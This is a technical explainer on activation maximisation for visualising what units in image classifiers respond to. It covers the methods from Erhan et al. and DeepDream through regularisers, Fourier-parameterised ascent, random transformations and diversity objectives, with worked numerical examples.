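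Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the ascent from nine random starting images per unit, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After each step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples, and they stopped when the activation barely rose. For a(x) they used the weighted sum that enters the unit, before its nonlinear function. This helps when a unit starts out inactive. For example, at (0.4, 0.1) the gradient of h₂ is zero, but the gradient of its weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 is still (1, 1).

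Erhan and colleagues used networks that were small by later standards, with three hidden layers, trained without labels on 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits or 12 × 12 pixel patches of photographs. For most units, nearly all the starting points led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them, since a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the input and could easily have many separate peaks. Some third-layer patterns looked like rough digits, and others like corners. To check that each pattern was specific to its unit, they fed it to the other units in the layer. It mostly activated the unit they had made it for, which is good evidence that the images described individual units and not just the layer or the data.

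When they moved to patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the results from different starts no longer agreed. They suspected that the method had worked earlier only because the data were simple, and doubted that one picture could represent a high-level unit in a network for larger images.

### Choosing what to maximise

The procedure works for any quantity that has a gradient. *Feature Visualization* lists the usual choices:

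| Objective | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Unit | Activation of one channel at one position |
| Channel | Activations of one channel at all positions |
| Layer | Squares of all the activations in a layer |
| Logit | Score of one class before the softmax |
| Probability | Output of the softmax for one class |

The unit and channel objectives are useful for finding out what one filter detects. The channel objective includes the filter's activation at every position, so repeating the pattern many times across the image can increase it. *Feature Visualization* uses the channel objective for most of its images.

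The layer objective is better known as DeepDream. In the Google research blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) usually started from a photograph instead of noise. They picked a layer and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever the layer already detected in it. A cloud that slightly resembled a bird turned into a detailed bird over many steps. Low layers produced strokes and ornaments, and higher layers produced animals and buildings.

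The objective explains this feedback. Google's code notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, maximises the L2 norm of the layer's activations, which has the same gradient direction as half the sum of their squares. That gradient is Σ aᵢ∇aᵢ, so each unit's gradient is weighted by its current activation. In the small network at (1.5, 0.1), h₁ is 1.4 and h₂ is 0.6. Their contributions are (1.4, −1.4) and (0.6, 0.6), so the step is in the direction (2, −0.8), mostly along h₁'s gradient. An inactive unit contributes nothing. A DeepDream picture therefore depends heavily on the starting photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that horizons tend to fill with towers, and leaves with birds and insects. Such a picture gives an impression of how abstract a layer's features are, but it is poor evidence about any particular unit.

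"Inceptionism: Going Deeper into Neural Networks" reports that images synthesised to activate the dumbbell class included muscular arms, and suggests that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The images do not establish this, but anyone with the training photographs can check it.

### Logits, probabilities and selective images

To visualise a class, one can maximise either its logit or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because, as the first section explained, lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise a probability. They also tried the probability and found that the results "were not visually prominent". *Feature Visualization* also reports better pictures from logits, but suggests a different reason, that the softmax may be hard to optimise through. It mentions an equivalent objective that is generally easier to optimise,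 but this did not seem to work better than the raw probabilities, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) argue in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, that an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. The impala logit may even end up higher. The image then shows what the hartebeest unit responds to, but perhaps not what distinguishes it from similar units. Nguyen et al. recommend selective images, which activate the chosen unit more than any other in its layer. They produce these by maximising the unit's softmax over the layer's activations, or the logarithm of that softmax.

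The derivatives of these two objectives differ in one factor:

∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ)

∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

If a thousand classes start with equal probabilities, each pᵢ is 0.001, so the gradient of pᵢ is a thousand times smaller than the gradient of log pᵢ. Nguyen and colleagues think this difference in scale may explain the poor results with probabilities, and they report that the logarithm works well in practice. The gradient of log pᵢ is the loss gradient from the first section with its sign reversed.

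But the logarithm does not remove Simonyan and colleagues' objection. Suppose the chosen class has the logit 3x₁ + 4x₂ and its only rival has 6x₁ + 4x₂. Among images of norm 1, (0.6, 0.8) maximises the chosen logit, but the chosen class scores 5 and the rival 6.8, so the network assigns the image to the rival. Maximising the probability or its logarithm gives (−1, 0), where the scores are −3 and −6. The chosen class wins, but nothing in the image raises its score. It seems sensible to make both images, since the first shows what raises the chosen class's score and the second shows what distinguishes the class from its rival. If the second looks nothing like the first, the network may be telling the classes apart mainly by evidence against the rival.

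### Class images with an L2 penalty

Simonyan and colleagues brought activation maximisation to networks trained on ImageNet. For each class c, they looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their network took images with the average training image already subtracted, so they began with an image of zeros, which stands for that average, and added the average back at the end for display. Their pictures contained recognisable pieces of the class, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often several times over in one image.

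The penalty amounts to an image prior, an assumption about what images normally look like. The 2019 survey shows that it corresponds to a Gaussian distribution centred on the average image. This is a very weak assumption, because shuffling a photograph's pixels into noise leaves its norm, and therefore the penalty, unchanged. The fox ears therefore can't have come from the penalty. For the same reason, the penalty limits the strength of high-frequency noise but does little else to suppress it.

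### High scores for unrecognisable images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) synthesised images without a regulariser, which is a penalty or operation that keeps the image away from unnatural patterns. They used AlexNet, a standard ImageNet classifier at the time. Starting from the average image plus very faint noise, they followed the gradient of a class's probability until that probability reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. The network's confidence was typically lower on real photographs, with a median for its top prediction of 60.3% over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 86.7% over those it classified correctly.

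The ascent quickly reached a probability of 99.99%, but the picture was still unreadable. This is some evidence against the idea that probabilities give poor pictures because they are hard to optimise.

The network gives high scores to some images that mean nothing to people, and gradient ascent is only one way to find them. Nguyen and colleagues evolved such images without using gradients, so the gradient effects of strides, pooling and ReLUs discussed earlier cannot be the only cause. They changed images at random and kept any change that raised a class's score. When they mutated pixels separately, the images looked like static, and after 20,000 generations, 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. When they evolved formulas that draw regular patterns, the median score reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

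The patterns contain features of the target class. The evolved "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. People could often see the connection once they knew the class. Removing some copies of a repeated element lowered the score slightly in many images, which suggests that the network adds up local evidence without requiring a coherent whole. The images also transferred between networks to some extent. Two networks that differed only in their random initial weights gave the same top class for about 64% of the regular patterns, though both were at least 99% confident on only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed on about 17% to 21%, compared with 0.1% expected by chance.

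Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that real photographs occupy, and an image deep inside that region may get a very high score without resembling any real photograph. If that is right, activation maximisation needs another source of information about natural images, because the class score doesn't supply enough.

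They then added regularisers. Shrinking the pixel values by 1% at each step, which has the same effect as an L2 penalty, made some class features recognisable but lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. With smaller steps and more blurring, some of the images were clearer, but many classes never reached 99% confidence.

### Regularising with an operator

Yosinski and colleagues set out to improve these pictures. They describe the products of unregularised ascent as a collection of "hacks", which include extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs without any overall arrangement. Their update alternates between a gradient step and a correction:

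x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here η is the step size, and r is an operator that takes an image and returns a slightly more regular one. An operator can do everything that a penalty does. For example, a gradient step on the penalty λ‖x‖² multiplies the image by 1 − 2ηλ, and r can do the same directly. An operator can also apply rules that no penalty on the image produces, such as zeroing the pixels that matter least to the unit, so that its effect on a given image depends on the unit. It doesn't need to be differentiable either. The 2019 survey writes the update as r(x) plus the gradient step, so the latest gradient step is not regularised. Yosinski and colleagues apply r after the gradient step, so the displayed image has always been regularised.

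They used four operators, each aimed at a different fault.

L2 decay multiplies the image by 1 − θ at each step, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating it. If θ is too large, the ascent fails, probably because the image shrinks faster than the gradient can build it up. This happens, for example, with the unit ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3), a step size of 0.1, θ = 0.5 and a starting image of (1, 1). After four steps the image has shrunk to about (0.34, 0.44), where the weighted sum is negative. The unit's output and gradient are then zero, so decay keeps shrinking the image towards zero.

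Gaussian blur suppresses high frequencies, which the gradient favours. A blur with a width of one pixel reduces an alternation between adjacent pixels to about 1% of its height, but leaves about 93% of the height of a wave that repeats every 16 pixels. Blurring took the most computation of the four operators, so Yosinski and colleagues applied it only every few steps. Several narrow blurs have the same effect as one wide one, so four blurs of width 0.5, for example, equal one of width 1. But *Feature Visualization* notes that blurring also discourages real edges.

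The gradient is generally not zero outside the main object, so the rest of the image gradually fills with patterns that each add a little to the activation. Clipping pixels with small norm removes this clutter by setting a pixel to zero if its norm over the three colours falls below a chosen percentile. Zero stands for the average image, so the background stays plain.

Clipping pixels with small contribution has the same purpose but uses the unit to decide which pixels to keep. A pixel's contribution is the change in activation when that pixel becomes zero. Measuring it directly would take a forward pass for each of the 51,529 pixels, so Yosinski and colleagues estimate it from one backward pass as

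|Σ_c x_c · ∂a/∂x_c|

where the sum runs over the three colours. This is gradient times input, so the estimate has the weaknesses described earlier. The two clipping rules can disagree. A pixel with a value of 10 and a derivative of 0.01 contributes 0.1, while one with a value of 1 and a derivative of 0.5 contributes 0.5. Clipping by norm removes the second pixel first, although it matters five times as much to the unit. When either rule was too strong, the pictures became harder to interpret.

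### The search for settings

Each operator helped a little on its own, and combinations helped more. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other:

| Setting | Combination A | Combination B | Combination C | Combination D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay per step | 0 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Blur width | 0.5 | no blur | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Steps between blurs | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
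| Percentile clipped by norm | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Percentile clipped by contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The combination with a norm percentile of 50 gave a sparse set of important regions. The one with a decay of 0.3 gave high-frequency detail, as expected, since it uses no blur and reduces the image's pixel values by 30% at every step, leaving less than 3% of any gradient after ten steps. The combination with a blur width of 1.0 gave broad, low-frequency patterns. Yosinski and colleagues judged it the best single choice and used it for most of their pictures. It uses no clipping and almost no decay, so nearly all of its regularisation comes from the blur. This fits the view that high-frequency noise is the main obstacle to a readable image.

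The same settings may not suit a different step size. Decay and blurring act at full strength however small the gradient step is, so a lower step size means more regularisation, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. For the linear unit with gradient (3, 4), the image settles at (2.7, 3.6) when the decay and step size are both 0.1. Halving the step size halves the result to (1.35, 1.8).

In practice the procedure runs as follows:

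1. Choose a unit, channel or logit, and start from the average image plus faint random noise. Nguyen and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the pixel range.
2. Run the image through the network and backpropagate from the chosen activation to the pixels.
3. Add η times the gradient to the image, then apply the operators.
4. Repeat for a few hundred steps, or until the activation stops rising.
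5. Repeat from several random starts and with several settings, and display all the results together.

Step 5 matters because a single image may show only one of the things that activate a unit. Yosinski and colleagues found that the images from different starts varied more in higher layers, with a large jump at the first fully connected layer. According to the 2019 survey, however, different random starts often lead to similar images, so similar images do not prove that the unit responds to only one pattern.

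Yosinski and colleagues report that a person could guess the class from a set of these images in nearly every case. They do not describe a formal test, and they chose the displayed images by hand. They also chose the settings by looking for recognisable results, so different settings might have produced images that were less recognisable but represented the unit equally well. Tsipras and colleagues call such methods "sophisticated", which describes this search better than it describes the saliency map, though each operator is simple.

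The scale of the structure in the pictures is one good reason to think that they nevertheless carry information from the network. Some of the synthesised beetles have parts that fit together over more than 100 pixels. Decay and clipping only shrink or delete pixels, and blurring only averages neighbours, so none of these operators could have arranged the parts of a beetle. The arrangement must have come from the network's weights.

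The other is a channel in the fifth layer that responds most strongly to dog faces. It also responded to flowers on a blanket in one picture. The synthesised images partly showed this response, although the nine training-image patches that activated the channel most contained no flowers.

### Total variation

A penalty can also target high frequencies directly, by comparing neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used one called total variation. Their task was inversion, which means finding an image that produces the same activations in a layer as a given photograph, but the penalty works equally well for activation maximisation. For an image x with one colour, it is

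R(x) = Σᵢⱼ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²]^(β/2)

Each term combines the differences between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. For a colour image, the penalty is the sum over the three colour channels. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph sharply increases this penalty but not the L2 penalty.

The exponent β determines how the penalty affects edges. In a row of pixels, a sudden change from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whatever β is. A gradual change through 0.5 also adds 1 when β = 1, but only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when β = 2. The standard choice, β = 1, therefore allows sharp edges, while β = 2 favours soft ones.

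Mahendran and Vedaldi expected sharp edges to be desirable, but β = 1 produced isolated spikes in networks that shrink the image. With max pooling, a single bright pixel can have the same effect as a bright patch, and its penalty is smaller. With β = 1, the penalty is about 3.4 for one pixel of height 1 on a flat background and about 11.4 for a block of 3 × 3 such pixels. Softening the spike by raising its four neighbours to 0.25 increases the penalty to 4.7, so the penalty favours keeping it sharp. With β = 2, the same softening lowers the penalty from 4 to 3. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but left the picture looking washed out.

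With β = 2, the penalty's gradient pulls each pixel towards the average of its neighbours, so it acts much like a Gaussian blur. It also has the same weakness, because it smooths edges that the unit responds to as well as noise.

In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) applied the penalty to activation maximisation on AlexNet and two VGG networks. They added a limit on pixel values, a soft penalty that pushes values away from that limit, and small random shifts of the image (covered in the next section). Units in different layers and networks have activations on very different scales, so a penalty suited to one may be too strong for another. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore divided each unit's activation by the largest value it reached on the ImageNet validation images and by the squared width of the area that the unit can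 respond to. The same penalty weights then worked for all the units, and 300 steps were enough.

Images synthesised for classes such as "tree frog", "goose" and "cheeseburger" contained easily identifiable parts of the object, or several copies of it, but the parts were fragmented and scrambled. This was interpreted as a sign that the networks are highly insensitive to pose and to whether part of the object is hidden. VGG-M gave sharper images than AlexNet, and the deeper VGG-16 tended to show larger objects with finer texture.

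For hidden channels, Mahendran and Vedaldi displayed the first ones in each layer, which makes their results a useful check on Yosinski and colleagues' hand-picked ones. The patterns grew more complex with depth, and some resembled objects or parts of objects, but many had no clear meaning. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that a meaning may depend on several channels acting together. The penalty may also have been too weak to reveal a meaning that was there.

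Most evidence about how people read such images comes from inversion. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of images reconstructed from AlexNet's activations with different amounts of regularisation, and asked which image's content was easier to understand. Some regularisation was always better than none, and for very deep layers strong regularisation was clearly best. The test measured only how readable the images were, and a stronger regulariser could make them more readable but less faithful.

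However, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels has limits. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) describes total variation as a weak but relatively unbiased prior, and reports that images reconstructed with it from AlexNet's fully connected layers were still noisy. The 2019 survey notes that an image made for "bell pepper" with hand-designed regularisers often shows several scattered pieces of pepper instead of a whole one. The network may have learned only local features, such as shiny green skin, and not the pepper's overall shape. But the procedure could also be responsible, because changing pixels one by one makes it easier to add another patch of skin than to assemble a whole pepper.

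## Changing how the image is parameterised and transformed

The penalties and operators in the previous section reduce noise by smoothing the image, which also removes real edges. *Feature Visualization* keeps the same objectives but applies the ascent to scaled Fourier coefficients instead of pixels, and at every step gives the network a slightly shifted, resized and rotated copy of the image.

### From no regulariser to real photographs

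*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods for showing what a unit responds to by how strongly they restrict the image:

| Restriction | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plain gradient ascent | The image fills with noise that activates the unit |
| Frequency penalty | Total variation or blurring suppresses fine patterns | Real edges disappear along with the noise |
| Random transformations | The image must still activate the unit after small shifts and rotations | The image can show only patterns that tolerate these changes |
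| Learned prior | A model of real images keeps the result realistic | A detail may come from the model instead of the network |
| Dataset examples | A search finds real photographs that activate the unit | Things that merely appear alongside the cause look like causes |

Further down the table, the images become more realistic, but it gets harder to tell why the unit responds to them. If a unit detects blue sky, for example, the photographs that activate it most might nearly all contain aeroplanes. Gradient ascent would probably draw only the sky, since adding an aeroplane would not raise the activation. Optimised images can still contain unexpected objects. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, synthesised images for the class "king crab" and found people holding the crab in some of them, as in the training photographs.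 The network probably learned this correlation, so including the people is accurate.

Photographs also have the advantage of resembling what the network will process in use, and a search can find images that activate a unit weakly or moderately as well as those that activate it most, whereas gradient ascent normally gives one extreme example. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists computation as a disadvantage of dataset search, but which method needs more computation depends on the number of units. One pass over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images can record the activations of every unit, while the procedure below takes 2,560 forward and backward passes per unit, so the search takes less computation for more than about 20 units.

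### Ascending on scaled Fourier coefficients

Any image is a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions. The image's Fourier coefficients give the strength and position of each wave. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, but the Fourier coefficients are largely uncorrelated, provided that the correlation between neighbours is the same everywhere in the image. In photographs, their size falls roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is the frequency. *Feature Visualization* therefore scales the frequencies to have equal energy, which amounts to writing each coefficient as

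X(f) = z(f) / f

and using z(f) as the variable to optimise.

Let g be the derivative of the activation with respect to X(f). By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to z(f) is g/f. A gradient step of size η therefore changes z(f) by ηg/f and X(f) by ηg/f². If the gradients at frequencies 1 and 10 are equal, one step changes the image 100 times more at frequency 1. Multiplying the gradient by a factor such as 1/f² is called preconditioning. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a follow-up article in the same journal, points out that preconditioning is equivalent to optimising a different set of variables.

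The published recipe uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each variable's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Adam's first step therefore changes every z(f) by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. The resulting change in the image at frequency f is proportional to 1/f, so the change at frequency 1 is about 10 times larger than at frequency 10, instead of 100 times larger.

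Adam has an advantage when the gradient is noisy. Suppose the gradient is 50 times as large at frequency 10 as at frequency 1. A plain step on the pixels then changes the image 50 times as much at frequency 10. A plain step on the scaled coefficients changes it twice as much at frequency 1, and a first Adam step on those coefficients changes it 10 times as much at frequency 1. On later steps, Adam also moves a variable less if its gradient keeps changing sign.

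Without the scaling, the Fourier transform makes no difference to plain gradient ascent, because it only rotates the coordinates. With Adam, the choice of coordinates also matters. Adam's first step on raw pixels changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, as in the fast gradient sign method. *Feature Visualization* finds that this direction contains more high-frequency noise than the ordinary gradient.

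*Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021) shows the details in a short program adapted from the code of Lucid, the article's software library. Dividing by f is impossible at f = 0, the image's average brightness, so the program uses the lowest non-zero frequency as a floor. In an image 128 pixels wide, the finest wave along a row has 64 times the lowest non-zero frequency. With equal gradients, a first Adam step therefore changes the lowest frequency 64 times as much as the finest, and a plain gradient step changes it 4,096 times as much.

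### Decorrelating the colours

The Fourier transform removes correlations between positions but not between colour channels. In photographs, a pixel with a high red value usually has high green and blue values too. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training set and removes them using the Cholesky factor of the channels' covariance matrix C, which is the lower triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = C. Gradient ascent adjusts uncorrelated values u for each pixel, and the pixel's colour is Lu.

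Suppose red and green each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. The factor L has rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44), so red is u₁ and green is 0.9u₁ + 0.44u₂. A gradient step on u changes the colours by the covariance matrix C times the gradient. If the gradient is (1, 1), which raises both colours, the change is (1.9, 1.9). If it is (1, −1), which makes the pixel redder and less green, the change is only (0.1, −0.1). Brightness therefore changes 19 times as fast as the difference between red and green, and the image is less likely to fill with the rainbow-coloured speckle that raw gradients produce.

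The code uses a square root of the covariance matrix C other than the Cholesky factor. The columns of the code's matrix are (0.26, 0.27, 0.27), which is close to grey; (0.09, 0, −0.09), which contrasts red with blue; and (0.02, −0.05, 0.03), which contrasts green with the other two colours. A plain gradient step changes the image in the same way for any matrix M with MMᵀ = C, but Adam scales the step for each variable separately, so its effect depends on M. With the code's matrix, the first Adam step changes the image about 3.6 times as much in the grey direction as in the red–blue direction, and 7.5 times as much as in the direction that contrasts green with the other two.

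### Speed or regularisation

Rescaling the variables does not move the objective's peaks. If there were only one peak, ascent on pixels and ascent on scaled coefficients would both eventually reach it. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only reaches the same peak faster or leads to a different one. Ordinary ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it may not have converged. But when the other regularisers are off, preconditioning seems to reduce high-frequency patterns.

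Baust and colleagues compare two ways of blurring. Blurring the image after every step is equivalent to adding a penalty, so it changes the objective. Blurring only the gradient leaves the objective unchanged but changes the measure of distance, as preconditioning does, so it delays fine patterns without preventing them. Suppose the blur halves the height of some fine wave, and each gradient step would add 1 to that height. If the blur acts on the image, the height goes to 0.5, then 0.75, and never exceeds 1. If it acts on the gradient, the height grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 50 after 100 steps.

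Their proposed Sobolev filter shrinks high frequencies in the gradient roughly as 1/f², as plain ascent on the scaled coefficients does. It gave crisper images than a Gaussian blur. To compare schemes, they reconstructed 1,000 photographs from one network's activations and measured how accurately another network classified the results. For VGG19, filtering only the gradient gave 43.5% accuracy, and filtering both the gradient and the image gave 13.8%. For DenseNet121, a deeper network, the figures were 4.5% and 10.4%. So neither approach is better in general, at least for reconstruction.

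Fine patterns do return in some networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the scaled Fourier method to synthesise ten images for each ImageNet class on a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and suggest that the scaling may stop working when a model is very deep.

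A change of variables can also alter the final result. Each peak has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the ascent reaches it, and new variables can enlarge some basins and shrink others. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates this with two numbers, x and y, each chosen to minimise (z² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1. If x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.1, gradient descent on x and y takes them to 1 and −1. Writing x = a + s and y = b + s keeps the objective the same but makes both numbers depend on s. The gradient moving x towards 1 is larger than the one moving y towards −1, so the change in s carries y past zero, and both end at 1.

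The article uses this effect to keep eyes and other landmarks in the same place across a series of images. The article does not prove that Fourier scaling changes the final image of a typical unit. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) likewise says only that this scaling may alter the basins of attraction.

The two explanations are hard to separate in runs of fixed length, because coarse structure appears first and stopping after 2,560 steps leaves fine patterns less time to grow. Running the ascent ten times as long is a useful check. If noise keeps building up, the image was readable partly because the run stopped early.

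### Random transformations

The second change is to transform the image at random before the network processes it. Instead of maximising the activation a(x), the ascent maximises

E over τ of [ a(τ(x)) ]

where τ is a random combination of small shifts, rotations and changes of size, and E is the average over such combinations. Each step uses only one τ, so the averaging happens over many steps. As with SmoothGrad, the result is the gradient of an averaged function.

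Random shifts of the image, or jitter, counteract the checkerboard that strided convolutions cause in the gradient. In the earlier example with a filter three pixels wide and a stride of 2, the gradient along a row was 2, 1, 2, 1. If the image moves by one pixel, the pixels that had a gradient of 2 now have 1, and the others have 2. Over many random shifts, every pixel averages 1.5 and the checkerboard disappears. An edge that a channel detects survives, because after a shift another unit in the same channel detects it at the new position.

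Rotating and resizing an image disrupt fine patterns that do not follow the pixel grid, but barely change the look of larger features such as a dog's ear. Rotating the image by 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, and enlarging it by 5% moves that point by 5. A wave that repeats every four pixels is inverted when it shifts by two, so a pattern that depends on the exact position of such waves soon stops working.

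Fel and colleagues measured the effect of the transformations using FlexiViT, another vision transformer. Removing them raised the Fourier method's average logit from 3.22 to 12.4, but made the images less like real photographs. FID, a measure of the difference between two sets of images, rose from 259.0 to 312.5. Most of the extra activation probably came from patterns that a small transformation would have destroyed. FID measures only how natural the images are, so the result does not show which version better describes the class unit.

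Researchers disagree about how much jitter contributes. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective, especially with a penalty on high frequencies. But *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) reports that, on a variant of AlexNet, total variation alone produced images just as good as total variation with jitter. Baust and colleagues also saw no significant improvement from adding jitter and several image sizes to their filters. These were judgements by eye. Strong smoothing may already have removed the noise that jitter would remove.

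### The published recipe

*Feature Visualization* applies both changes to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The procedure is:

1. Choose an objective, usually the activation of one channel, and start from small random values for the scaled Fourier coefficients. Lucent, a PyTorch library for feature visualisation, uses a standard deviation of 0.01 by default.
2. Divide each coefficient by its frequency, apply the inverse Fourier transform and convert the result to correlated colours. The code then applies a sigmoid function, which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.
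3. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at the edges.
4. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
5. Resize it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
6. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
7. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels, then crop the padding.
8. Run the network, backpropagate from the objective to the Fourier coefficients and take an Adam step with a learning rate of 0.05.
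9. Repeat steps 2 to 8 until the total is 2,560 steps.

An appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows an image for every channel, so readers do not have to rely on hand-picked examples. Google's announcement of the article described a progression through the network's layers from edges to textures, patterns, parts of objects and whole objects. *Feature Visualization* calls its images much better than those from ordinary ascent, but notes that a fair comparison is difficult because each method has its own best settings.

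The scaled Fourier transform also helps with other objectives. In style transfer, an optimised image combines the content of one picture with the style of another. Almost all style transfer used VGG networks, because other architectures gave poor results. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* got good results from another network by parameterising the image this way, though its implementation also used random transformations. The article suggests that checkerboard patterns in the gradient may have been part of the problem.

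More recent work suggests that having fewer variables also helps. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied a version of the method to a model that predicts brain activity from video. They maximised the predicted response of a brain area that responds most strongly to faces, and got images with eyes, noses and mouths. In colour, the predicted response was 0.343, but the image had fine pink and teal texture over the face. In greyscale, with a third as many variables, the response was almost the same, 0.339, and the texture was gone. Starting at low resolution and adding finer detail later raised the ratio of the target area's response to that of other areas from 3.59 to 13.33, though in greyscale this was not clearly better.

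Even the greyscale image produced a predicted response about four times as high as the one face photograph Bladon and Bent tried (0.080). The image with the highest activation did not show the clearest face, so they advise generating images in several runs and choosing one by eye. This gives a more readable picture but lets the viewer's expectations influence the choice.

### One image shows one facet

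A single synthesised image may show only one of the things that activate a unit. One channel in the middle of GoogLeNet gave an image with two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* then optimised several images together, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges curving upwards. The common element was the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

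The diversity term compares images by their Gram matrices, a method borrowed from style transfer. If aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p, the entries of the matrix are

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

Entry (i, j) of an image's Gram matrix is large if channels i and j are active at the same positions. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of all pairs of images. Maximising this term together with the unit's activation makes the images differ more from each other.

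For example, a layer might have two channels and two positions. In image A, both channels have an activation of 1 at the first position and 0 at the second. Image B is the same with the positions swapped. Both images have a Gram matrix with four entries of 1, so their similarity is 1. In image C, the first channel is active only at the first position and the second channel only at the second. Its Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its similarity to A is 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of features, but not moving the same pattern to another position.

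In a higher layer, one channel's images showed several types of ball. But the diversity term can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, and it does not necessarily divide the examples as a person would, for instance by putting footballs in one image and tennis balls in another. If one image has a much lower activation than the rest, the diversity term may be responsible for what makes it different. Researchers can also easily test each proposed facet by checking whether photographs of that kind activate the unit.

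An earlier method, by Nguyen and colleagues, gets its variety from the dataset. For a class such as "bell pepper", they recorded the 4,096 activations that each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs produced in a layer near the output. They reduced each photograph's activations to 50 numbers and then to two, and grouped the photographs into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre and started gradient ascent from that average, with total variation and jitter as regularisers.

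The resulting images showed red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups. For "grocery store", they included rows of produce, a cashier and the front of a shop. The network classified some of these images as "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second. For each unit in a hidden layer, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images that activated it most. The first two layers had no noticeable facets, and the facets became more varied from the third layer onwards.

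The starting image supplies some of the colour and layout, so these are only partial evidence about the unit. The ascent does change the details, however. When it started from a photograph of ostriches, it kept the general scene but changed the number of birds. Sometimes the starting facet disappeared altogether, and photographs of stuffed peppers turned into images of whole peppers. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may just have a larger basin of attraction. The number of clusters is chosen by hand, so ten images do not mean that a unit has ten facets.

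*Feature Visualization* describes clustering as better at separating facets naturally, but perhaps less helpful for understanding how the network will behave on different data. The diversity term doesn't need a dataset, so it can show combinations that no photograph contains. Using both gives a broader picture of the unit than using either alone.

### Units and directions

Some units have facets with no obvious connection. Optimising one GoogLeNet channel with the diversity term produced images of cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Cats and foxes have similar faces, but a single description that also covers cars is hard to find. *Feature Visualization* takes such channels as a sign that units may be the wrong parts of a network to interpret.

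An image that seems to mix several things can turn out to represent one abstract idea. Nguyen and colleagues found a hidden unit whose image combined a turtle with a scuba diver. The photographs that activated the unit most also included whales and sharks, so "something underwater" may describe it well. However, the researchers could not rule out that their clusters had mixed several facets.

The alternative is to interpret combinations of units. The activations of n units form a vector, which is a point in n-dimensional activation space. A single unit corresponds to one axis of this space, while a direction v can combine many units. For example, suppose one unit computes "cat + car" and another "cat − car", where each word stands for the strength of that feature in the image. An image that maximises the first unit may contain both a cat and a car. But the sum of the two units depends only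 on cats and their difference only on cars, so the network represents the two features separately even though neither has its own unit.

An image can be synthesised for a direction v in the same way as for a single unit, using v · a as the objective, where a is the vector of unit activations. The gradient of this objective is the sum of the units' gradients, each multiplied by its entry in v. In one of the article's examples, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produced a black and white mosaic.

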